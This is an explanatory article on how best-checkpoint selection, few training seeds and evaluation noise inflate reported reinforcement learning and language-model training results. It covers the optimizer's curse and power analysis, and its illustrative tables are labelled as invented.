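# Best-checkpoint selection and optimistic reporting in reinforcement learning results

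## How does a reinforcement learning experiment become one reported number?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Go and Atari games and control simulated robots, and AI companies now use it in the later stages of training language models. A paper that proposes a new reinforcement learning method usually leads with one score. The experiment produced many more scores, often hundreds, and the authors had a good deal of freedom in choosing how to reduce them to one.

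Researchers can use that freedom to select the best checkpoint, which means reporting a training run at the point when it scored highest. They can also train only a few times, or tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with. These choices tend to make a method look better than it is, even when researchers make them in good faith.

### The basic vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. In modern work the rule is a neural network, and people also use the word loosely for the whole trained agent. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines the *return* as the total reward over an *episode*, which is one sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. Many versions shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement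 Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the standard example of a cart balancing a pole. The policy pushes the cart left or right, each step with the pole still up earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. Without shrinking, the return is the number of steps the pole stayed up.

A policy's true performance is its expected return, the average over every episode it could produce. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers can compute this only in small, fully known environments, so elsewhere they estimate it by averaging over a finite sample of episodes. A published score is one of these estimates.

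A *training run* is one complete training of a policy. During the run, the software saves copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, and their scores plotted against training time form the *learning curve*. A *training seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of a run. In the grid-world experiment in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the training seed set the network's initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random choice of actions during training. An *evaluation seed* fixes the randomness of testing, such as which words a trained language model samples. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy.

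Learning curves in reinforcement learning tend to be jagged because of where the training data come from. An image classifier trains on a fixed set of labelled pictures, whereas a reinforcement learning policy generates its own data by acting. The quality of the data therefore depends on what the policy has already learned, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) stress in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. If a small sample of episodes makes a poor action look good, the update makes that action more common, and the policy moves into situations it has rarely met. The next batch of data comes from those situations, and performance may dip and recover, or collapse. Algorithms that limit the size of each update reduce these swings, but Echevarrieta and colleagues note that they do not eliminate them. The last checkpoint of a run can easily be worse than one saved much earlier.

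### Language models

Lambert describes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. Third, the language model generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer.

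*Direct alignment algorithms* use the same preference data but skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. The most prominent, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Standard DPO does not train on text the model generates during training, but it still has seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameters, so the same reporting problem applies.

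*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The reward is 1 if the final number matches the answer key or the code passes its tests, and usually 0 otherwise. The model attempts each problem several times, and the update makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

When a program can check answers, the usual score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, gives the formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, pass@k is estimated as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n, which researchers average over the questions. The result also depends on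 the sampling settings. For example, a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers often have another language model compare answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as a set of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a GPT-4 judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer beats one written by GPT-4, and the *win rate* is the average of those probabilities. These judges tend to favour long answers and are sensitive to the order in which the answers appear. *SP^2DPO* (2026) therefore randomises the order and reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

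### Three hundred scores for one method

Suppose a team tests a new RLVR method at 3 learning rates, with 5 training seeds for each, which makes 15 runs. It saves 20 checkpoints per run and scores each checkpoint once on 500 maths problems, with one sampled answer per problem. The team then has 300 scores for a single method. For each run, the table shows invented scores, in per cent correct, for the final checkpoint and for the highest-scoring of the 20 checkpoints.

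| Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 / 43 | 43 / 44 | 42 / 44 | 40 / 42 | 44 / 45 | 42.0 / 43.6 |
| Middle | 48 / 52 | 52 / 54 | 45 / 50 | 50 / 53 | 47 / 51 | 48.4 / 52.0 |
| High | 51 / 56 | 33 / 47 | 55 / 58 | 29 / 45 | 46 / 52 | 42.8 / 51.6 |

To print one number, the team has to settle several things:

- which learning rate to report
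- whether all runs count, or only the best one, or only those that "trained properly"
- which checkpoint stands for a run
- whether to average over runs before or after picking the best checkpoint
- whether to use a mean, a median or something else
- how to sample and grade the answers in the first place

Echevarrieta and colleagues found three rules in open-source reinforcement learning libraries for choosing which policy to return: the last one, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one that did best in separate validation episodes. They observe that many researchers use whichever policy the library returns, so the choice of checkpoint is often not a conscious one.

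Here are some of the figures the team could print. For the averaged learning curve, we assume the mean of the five middle-rate runs peaked at 49.8 shortly before the end of training.

| What the number is | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any checkpoint in any run | 58 |
| Highest final score of any run | 55 |
| Each run's own best checkpoint, averaged over 5 seeds, middle rate | 52.0 |
| Final checkpoint, high rate, without the two runs that ended at 33 and 29 | 50.7 |
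| Peak of the averaged learning curve, middle rate | 49.8 |
| Final checkpoint, averaged over 5 seeds, middle rate | 48.4 |
| Final checkpoint, averaged over all 15 runs | 44.4 |

All of these figures are correct, but they span almost 14 points. The 58 comes from a learning rate at which two of the five runs went badly wrong, which the headline figure doesn't show. Both 52.0 and 49.8 are "best checkpoint, five seeds", but 52.0 uses each run's own best checkpoint, while 49.8 uses the same training step for all five runs. The lowest figure, 44.4, is also debatable, since nobody would deploy the low learning rate after seeing these results. Still, it is a fair estimate of the score someone would get by picking one of these rates blindly.

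The evaluation protocol can shift all 300 scores at once. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tested five checkpoints of one model on 200 school maths problems, using both sampled answers and greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Greedy decoding scored about 3 points higher. Training improved the score by 3.3 points under either protocol, so the choice of protocol did not affect comparisons made within it. However, comparing a new method's greedy score with an old method's sampled score would have produced a false gain about as large as the real effect of training.

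*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) states its reporting rule in just one paragraph: three training seeds per method, the final checkpoint at a fixed number of steps, no selection by validation score, and a mean and standard deviation over the three runs. The corresponding figure in the running example is 48.4.

### Where the noise comes from

Scores in the first table differ partly because the learning rates differ. Scores within a row differ for other reasons, which are worth distinguishing because each has its own remedy.

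*Evaluation noise* is the change in score when the same checkpoint retakes the same test with a new evaluation seed. With 500 questions, one sampled answer each and a score near 50 per cent, its standard deviation can reach √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that repeated tests of one reasoning model differed by over 3 points with 16 or fewer answers per question, compared with a deviation of around 1 point with 64. The noise also varies a lot by benchmark. Lambert reports that during the development of Olmo 3, an open language model, the standard deviation over three repeats ranged from 0.16 points on a trivia test to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

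*Checkpoint noise* is the fluctuation in performance during a single training run as the policy improves and worsens. The saved models really do differ, so testing one of them more carefully doesn't remove this noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, estimates it from the scatter of scores over the last few checkpoints of a run, though that scatter also includes some evaluation noise.

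*Run-to-run noise* is the variation in results between training runs that differ only in their seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured it for fine-tuned models under greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling answers. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty that comes from testing on a particular sample of 1,000 questions. Most papers report only the uncertainty from the sample of questions, or none at all.

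Evaluation noise is easily mistaken for differences between training runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot arms by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it had the same problem. With 100 demonstrations, one training seed gave a policy that succeeded in 6 trials out of 10, while another gave 0 out of 10 and then 0 again on a re-test. That looks like a real difference between runs. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed's policy scored 7 to the first's 3, but the same checkpoint that scored 7 scored only 2 six days later. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found something similar in RLVR, where researchers sort training problems by how often a model solves them. Some problems fell into different categories depending on the training seed, but resampling answers from one fixed checkpoint reproduced about 81 per cent of that disagreement.

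Reveron-Fonseca separated the sources properly, with 30 training seeds for each of two small networks and three extra evaluations of every checkpoint. In simplified form, if a team trains S runs and scores each one R times, the variance of the average is

V(run) / S + V(evaluation) / (S × R).

More runs shrink both terms, while more evaluations shrink only the last. Evaluation noise made up 25 per cent of the variance in the gap between the two networks' final success rates, so tripling the evaluations only reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a true 5-point gap from 43 to 36. But it made up 76 per cent of the variance in a different summary of the same runs, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the better network had "acquired" the task, and re-testing flipped that verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Which source of noise dominates therefore depends on the measure.

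### Claims about a model and claims about a method

Patterson and colleagues distinguish the *agent*, a single trained individual, from the *algorithm*, the process that produces agents. They compare this to research on laboratory rats, where an experimenter who wants to describe a subspecies would test more than one rat in the maze. Reporting that a saved model scores x is likewise different from claiming that the method yields x.

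The team in the example needs only one checkpoint to support a claim about a model. It can take the checkpoint that scored 58, test it again on fresh problems with many sampled answers, and report the new score. That score will probably be lower than 58, since the team picked the checkpoint for its high score. The other 299 checkpoints don't matter to someone who only wants to use that model, even if it came from a lucky run. Lambert recommends roughly this approach to people building a model for release, who would sweep the learning rate, run several seeds on the best settings, and keep the strongest result.

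A claim about the method is a claim about the distribution of outcomes that the next person to run it should expect. At the middle learning rate, the team's evidence is five final scores with a mean of 48.4 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Even a mean can mislead about the typical run. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simple driving task, the average return was about −425. The most likely return was about −450, but a minority of agents with returns around −250 raised the average.

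A single run cannot reveal a spread like that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* identifies the faulty inference that if recipe A scored x and recipe B scored less, B is worse. This assumes that a second run of recipe A would also score x, which the paper's authors admit they had never checked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, accepts a single seed for quantities whose variation can be bounded from within the run, but not for a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning.

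Many papers still stop at one training run because retraining takes so much compute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines whether an extra stage of training on alignment-related text changes how models behave, explains that most of its results rest on a single model because testing one model over many episodes takes much less compute than retraining. It did repeat the last fine-tuning stage several times for one configuration. Testing over many episodes establishes how that one model behaves, but only more training runs can show whether a model retrained from the same recipe would behave the same way.

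## Why does the best of many noisy scores overstate performance?

A checkpoint's score depends on how good the checkpoint is and on luck in the test. The highest of many scores tends to have benefited from good luck, which does not carry over to the next test. The highest score therefore overstates the checkpoint's performance on average, even if each score is unbiased on its own.

### The derivation

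Let checkpoint i have true performance μᵢ and observed score Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ averages zero. Anyone who picked a checkpoint in advance and tested it repeatedly would get μᵢ on average. Suppose instead that the team looks at all K scores and reports the highest. Call the checkpoint with the highest score b, and the one that is truly best t. Then, every time,

X_b − μ_b ≥ X_b − μ_t ≥ X_t − μ_t.

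The left inequality holds because no checkpoint has a higher true performance than t, and the right one because no checkpoint has a higher score than b. The expression on the far right averages zero because the noise does not affect which checkpoint is t. So the selection bias, which is the average of X_b − μ_b, cannot be negative. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof of a theorem from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on how organisations choose between projects.

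Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest score is an unbiased estimate of the best option's true value only if that option always scores highest. If noise can sometimes push another option's score above it, the highest score is too high on average. The proof holds for any noise distribution, and the errors need not be independent.

The size of the bias is easiest to work out when all K checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation s. With two checkpoints, the larger score equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The average is unbiased, so the bias is half the expected distance. The difference between the two scores has standard deviation s√2 and an average size of 2s/√π, so the bias is s/√π, or about 0.56s.

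For larger K, the chance that all K scores fall below some value x is F(x)^K, where F(x) is the chance that one score does. The mean of that distribution, measured from the true performance, is s times a constant:

| Checkpoints compared (K) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias, in units of s | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, choosing the best of 10 checkpoints produces a bias of 1.54s, and adding another 90 checkpoints increases it by less than 1s. The bias can be larger if the noise has occasional extreme values. Van Hasselt quotes a bound that holds for any distribution. When all the errors have the same variance, this bound is s√(K − 1) for K checkpoints, which is 4.4s for 20 checkpoints.

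The invented team from the previous section scored 20 checkpoints per run on 500 problems. Its evaluation noise could reach 2.2 points, so picking the best of 20 equally good checkpoints could raise the reported score by as much as 4.2 points. At the middle learning rate, each run's best checkpoint beat its final one by 3.6 points on average. Noise alone could account for that whole gap, so the table is not good evidence that the best-scoring checkpoints were better than the final ones.

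### When the errors move together

Checkpoints from one run are usually evaluated on the same test, so a test that happens to be easy raises all their scores. The errors in those scores are therefore positively correlated, which makes the bias from reporting the best score smaller than if the errors were independent.

Suppose each error has standard deviation s and every pair of errors has correlation r. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance r·s² and a part specific to that checkpoint with variance (1 − r)·s². The shared part averages zero and moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint is selected. The selection bias comes only from the specific parts, which have standard deviation s√(1 − r), so it is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves 71 per cent of the bias, and even a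 correlation of 0.9 leaves 32 per cent.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the truth by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are wrong in the same direction and choosing between them adds no bias.

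### Thirty maths problems

Scores on small tests are noisy. Suppose a test has 30 problems and a model's true accuracy is 30 per cent. With one sampled answer per problem, the standard error is at most √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. If a run has 20 checkpoints that are all exactly this good, the best of them will look up to 1.87 × 8.4 = 15.6 points too good. A reader could see a score of about 46 per cent and a peak in the learning curve even though the model never improved.

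Sampling 16 answers per problem divides the standard error by four, to 2.1 points, and reduces the bias to about 3.9 points, which is still as large as many improvements that papers report.

Both figures are upper limits because they treat every problem as equally hard. A problem that the model solves with probability p contributes variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always or never succeeds. Averaged over the test, this comes to

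p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p),

where p̄ is the overall accuracy and Var(p) is the variance of the solving probabilities across problems. The more the problems differ in difficulty, the less noise is left. In the extreme case, a model that always solves the same 9 problems and never solves the other 21 scores exactly 30 per cent every time. For something less extreme, let the model solve 10 of the problems 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 problems 10 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is still 30 per cent, but the standard error falls from 8.4 to 6.6 points. The bias for 20 checkpoints falls from 15.6 to 12.3 points with one answer per problem, and from 3.9 to 3.1 with sixteen.

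That calculation takes the 30 problems as given. Usually the team wants to draw conclusions about maths problems in general, so the choice of problems is another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *data noise*. In the example, its variance is 26.7 squared points and that of the evaluation noise is 43.3. They add up to 70, which brings the standard error back to 8.4 points. But if the same problems are hard for all 20 checkpoints, the checkpoints share the data noise. Their errors then have a correlation of 26.7/70, or 0.38. Multiplying 8.4 by √(1 − 0.38) gives 6.6 points again, because unequal difficulty and correlated errors describe the same effect in this case.

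The agreement breaks down when checkpoints differ in which problems they can solve. One checkpoint may be better at geometry and another at algebra, with the same overall accuracy. If the test contains a lot of geometry, the first will score higher, and a team that picks it has selected on data noise. The team can detect this by testing on new problems, but not by sampling more answers to the same 30 problems.

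### Why the same rule for both methods is not enough

Best-checkpoint reporting favours methods with noisier scores, even when it is applied to every method, because the bias is proportional to the noise. The bias cancels in a comparison only if it is equally large for every method.

Take two methods whose checkpoints all have a true score of 50. Both save 20 checkpoints with independent errors, but the first method's scores have a noise of 2 points and the second's have a noise of 6. Reporting the best checkpoint of each gives, on average,

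- 50 + 1.87 × 2 = 53.7 for the first method
- 50 + 1.87 × 6 = 61.2 for the second.

The rule creates a 7.5-point difference between equally good methods. If the first method were truly 5 points better, it would still come second, with a score of 58.7. Saving more checkpoints also increases the gain from selection. With a noise of 4 points, a method gains 10.0 points if it saves 100 checkpoints and 4.7 points if it saves 5.

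Noise levels differ a lot between trained agents. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents with three standard algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, then had each agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the scores of agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, covered nearly the whole range available in the first level. On Q*bert, agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, mostly scored well above or well below their mean of about 2,425, and few games ended near it. They warn that when scores vary this much, picking the highest one favours the most variable agent over the one with the best expected score. They add that the bias grows with fewer or shorter test episodes. A team that tests its baseline over 100 episodes and its new method over 10 therefore favours the new method, perhaps without noticing.

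Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found cases where a shared rule treated methods unequally, though in ordinary classification rather than reinforcement learning. They compared three classifiers on 13 standard data sets, each split many times into training and test parts. Under a fair protocol, which tuned the hyperparameters afresh for every split, the three were statistically indistinguishable. Many published papers had used a protocol that took less computation, tuning on only the first five splits and using the median of those five settings for every split.

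When kernel ridge regression was evaluated with a faster but biased protocol and two other classifiers with the fair one, it appeared significantly better than both, a result Cawley and Talbot rightly call spurious. Using the biased protocol for every classifier did not make the comparison fair either, because some benefited more than others. On a heart disease data set, it lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 percentage points, but that of a Gaussian process classifier by only 0.27. The difference in bias between these two classifiers was statistically significant on 5 of the 13 data sets, and kernel ridge regression benefited more on all five. In a further experiment, Cawley and Talbot deliberately made the tuning noisier, and the biased protocol hid the resulting loss of performance.

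The lower-compute protocol differs from taking a maximum because part of its advantage came from the median, which smoothed out bad tuning results that a real user would have had to accept. Still, it shows that a biased protocol can favour one method even when everybody follows it. Which method benefits is hard to predict, and it need not be the one a paper proposes. When *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on RLVR, compared rules for choosing checkpoints, picking the peak helped its baselines slightly more than its new methods.

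### How much of the gap is real?

The winning checkpoint may also have scored highest because it is better. Policies can improve and then collapse during training. In the invented table, one run at the high learning rate scored 47 at its best checkpoint and 33 at its final one. Evaluation noise of 2.2 points cannot plausibly explain a 14-point gap, so most of the gap must be a real loss of performance.

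If true performance varies between checkpoints with variance τ², and evaluation noise adds variance s², the observed scores have variance τ² + s². When both are roughly normal, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint that is real is

h = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the checkpoints' true performance has a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 4. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10 checkpoints will score about 7.7 points above the average, but only 36 per cent of that lead, or 2.8 points, is real. The other 4.9 points are noise and will disappear, on average, when the team retests the checkpoint on fresh items. If the same observed spread came entirely from real differences, the whole lead would be real, and if it came entirely from noise, none of it would be. The learning curve shows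 only the combined spread, so the team also needs an estimate of the noise to tell these cases apart.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this calculation to systems in which a language model proposes several changes, tests them and keeps the best. It estimates τ² by subtracting the part that noise would produce from the spread of the candidates' scores. For changes that were kept, it also measures the overstatement directly, as the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items. The formula fits the last stretch of a training run, when scores fluctuate around a plateau, better than it fits the whole run, where early checkpoints are usually much worse than late ones.

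True differences reduce the bias more slowly than one might think. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart, each measured with a noise of 1. They later found an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the truly best | Selection bias |
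|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With three checkpoints at 48, 50 and 52 and a noise of 2 points, the team picks the best one almost three times out of four, but its reported score is still 1.1 points too high on average. The original paper had a bias of 0.22 for a gap of 1, instead of 0.54. Comparing the winning score with the true value of the best checkpoint, rather than the chosen one, gives about 0.22. The two biases differ because the team sometimes picks the wrong checkpoint, and then it loses real performance as well as reporting an inflated score.

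A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint gives an unbiased estimate of its true performance. The result tends to fall below the true performance of the best checkpoint in the run, since the team may not have chosen that one. Van Hasselt notes that for typical families of distributions, including the normal, no estimator of the best option's true value is unbiased in every case. The shortfall hardly matters to someone who will use the chosen checkpoint.

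The overstatement matters more for claims about a method. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which candidate looked best on the items used in the search from the question of how well the whole procedure would do on average if someone repeated the search and used whatever it returned on new data. The paper is about prompt tuning, but the second question is the right one for a training method too. If the best checkpoint is truly better than the last, the gain comes from training and then selecting a checkpoint on a selection set, so users who skip the selection step will not get it.

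### A bias with many discoverers

The best-known version of the effect comes from auctions. Several firms bid for a contract, each estimates the cost with some error, and the lowest bidder wins. That firm has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Smith and Winkler described the corresponding problem for a single decision-maker who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one, and called it the *optimizer's curse*. This is closer to choosing a checkpoint because there are no rival bidders.

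Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and a co-author independently worked out much the same thing for decision trees and published it in 2007. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by that co-author, points out that picking the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy, and nothing else is known about the options, the top scorer is still the best guess. The mistake is to expect its true value to match the estimate.

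In 2000, David Jensen and Paul Cohen named this general pattern in machine learning a *multiple comparison procedure*. As Clary and colleagues recount, they defined it as any process that generates several items, scores each with some variability, and selects the one with the highest score. Learning algorithms routinely do this internally, for example when they choose between candidate models. Jensen and Cohen's analysis explains why cross-validation is useful, since it scores a model on data not used to fit it.

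Researchers also pick the best of many noisy scores when they choose among hyperparameter settings. Van Hasselt cites an example from Varma and Simon, who tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where the true error was 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. The best setting had an estimated error of 41.7 per cent, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had learned something.

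Cawley and Talbot showed that selection can make the model itself worse, as well as inflate its reported score. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one to reduce its cross-validation error. That error fell throughout tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning fitted chance patterns in the particular sample. They call this *over-fitting in model selection*, and it gets worse with more hyperparameters. On the heart disease data, a version of kernel ridge regression with a separate scale for each input did better on the selection criterion than the simple version, but its test error was 22.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for the simple version.

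Reinforcement learning researchers know the same bias from inside one of their own algorithms. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate, Q, of the future return from each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

reward + γ × (highest Q among the actions available next),

where γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. The Q values are noisy, so the highest of them is too high on average. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) puts the error compactly: the algorithm estimates the expected maximum when it needs the maximum expected value. If the true values are equal and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −e and +e, the excess with m actions is γ·e·(m − 1)/(m + 1). That is 82 per cent of γe for ten actions.

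Unlike a reporting bias, this bias also affects training, because each inflated estimate becomes part of the target for others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. They compared the values DQN predicted during training with the returns its trained policies later earned. In the six games they plotted, the predictions ended up consistently too high, sometimes enormously so. In two games with extreme overestimation, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

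Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to select the next action and a second to evaluate it, so an overestimate by the first no longer automatically raises the value estimate. The second network is an older copy of the first, so their errors are still related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the fix as partial. Even so, van Hasselt and colleagues got much more accurate values and better play on several games. Selecting a checkpoint on one set and testing it on another applies the same principle.

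Separating the data used to select a model from the data used to report its performance is routine in much of machine learning, but less established in reinforcement learning. Patterson and colleagues observe that ideas such as train and test splits and model selection are "either different or non-existent" in the field. In a classic experiment, the agent is trained and scored in the same simulated environment, often on the same episodes. There is no separate test set to hold back, so nothing in the usual workflow prompts researchers to test the winning checkpoint again.

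## How far can a handful of training runs mislead?

A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint doesn't show how the method would do in another training run. Most papers base their claims about a method on three to five training runs, and many on one. Even without any selection, an average over so few runs can be far from the method's true average, and two equally good methods can look clearly different.

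### One algorithm against itself

The best-known demonstration is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson, Islam and colleagues. They trained TRPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The runs used identical hyperparameters and differed only in their training seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there is no true difference.

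Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits will look alarming by chance. A single split therefore shows that the problem can happen, but not how often.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests find a difference between identical algorithms. They first compared two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah, presented as two unnamed "famous" algorithms but both produced by the same code for DDPG, a standard method. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031, and a 95 per cent confidence interval put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points of return. Next they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly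 more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, did so about 10 per cent of the time.

A suitable test keeps the false-alarm rate for a single comparison near the chosen level. But many papers report two averages and no test. Even with tests, 20 separate comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce about one false alarm on average if the method had no effect.

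### A hundred runs per game

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, applied the resampling idea to published results. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives an agent only 100,000 steps in each, or two to three hours of play. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five recent algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. Each run's score was its average return over 100 episodes after training, rescaled so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. An algorithm is usually summarized by the median of its 26 game averages. To measure how much this median varies by chance, they drew 100,000 random groups of runs for each group size and computed the median for each group.

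The medians changed enough to alter conclusions. Published figures had put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. With five runs, the 95 per cent interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so the data were compatible with either a large improvement or a loss. Researchers commonly believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but Agarwal and colleagues put the number for this benchmark at 50 to 100.

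They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25 per cent improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10 per cent improvement took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, two identical experiments could still differ by 20 per cent with 100 runs each.

Small samples also bias the median. Noise in individual games can change which games fall in the middle of the ranking, and this shifts the expected median by an amount that depends on the algorithm. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, compared with its average advantage of 0.08 over one version of DrQ. This bias is one reason Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs.

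More training runs would not have fixed every comparison, because some papers had changed the evaluation protocol. CURL's reported score, which appeared to beat DER's, was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far above CURL's reported one, and DER came out ahead under a common protocol. For another algorithm, SUNRISE, the reported results used the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a hyperparameter that had no effect and picking the best of eight "settings" for each game. That alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

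### How many runs does a comparison need?

Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation of a score, d the true difference between two methods, and n the number of runs per method. The average of n runs has variance s²/n, so the gap between two such averages has standard deviation s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs an observed gap of 1.96 of these standard deviations. To clear that bar 80 per cent of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. Setting d equal to 2.80 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

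n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(s/d)² ≈ 15.7 (s/d)².

If the true difference between two methods equals the run-to-run standard deviation, the comparison needs about 16 runs per method. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to about 63. Colas and colleagues described this kind of calculation, called a *power analysis*, for reinforcement learning. They used the t-distribution, which is somewhat stricter when runs are few and raises the 16 to 17.

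In the invented RLVR example, the five runs at the middle learning rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Confirming a true 2-point gain over another method with the same spread would take 29 runs per method. *What Broke & Why* measured a standard deviation of about 5 points in its own reinforcement learning runs on language models. With that much spread, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99.

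Researchers who train too few runs can miss real improvements. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG and saw average returns of 3,523 and 4,905 after five runs each (p = 0.1). They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true difference of that size 51 per cent of the time with five runs each, and 19 per cent with ten. When they trained ten of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

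The number of runs needed depends on s, the standard deviation across runs, which researchers usually estimate from a small pilot study. An estimate from five pilot runs can easily be 40 per cent too low. In one of the paper's examples, that error would lead a team to plan 7 runs per method when it needed 17. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers use for the experiment itself.

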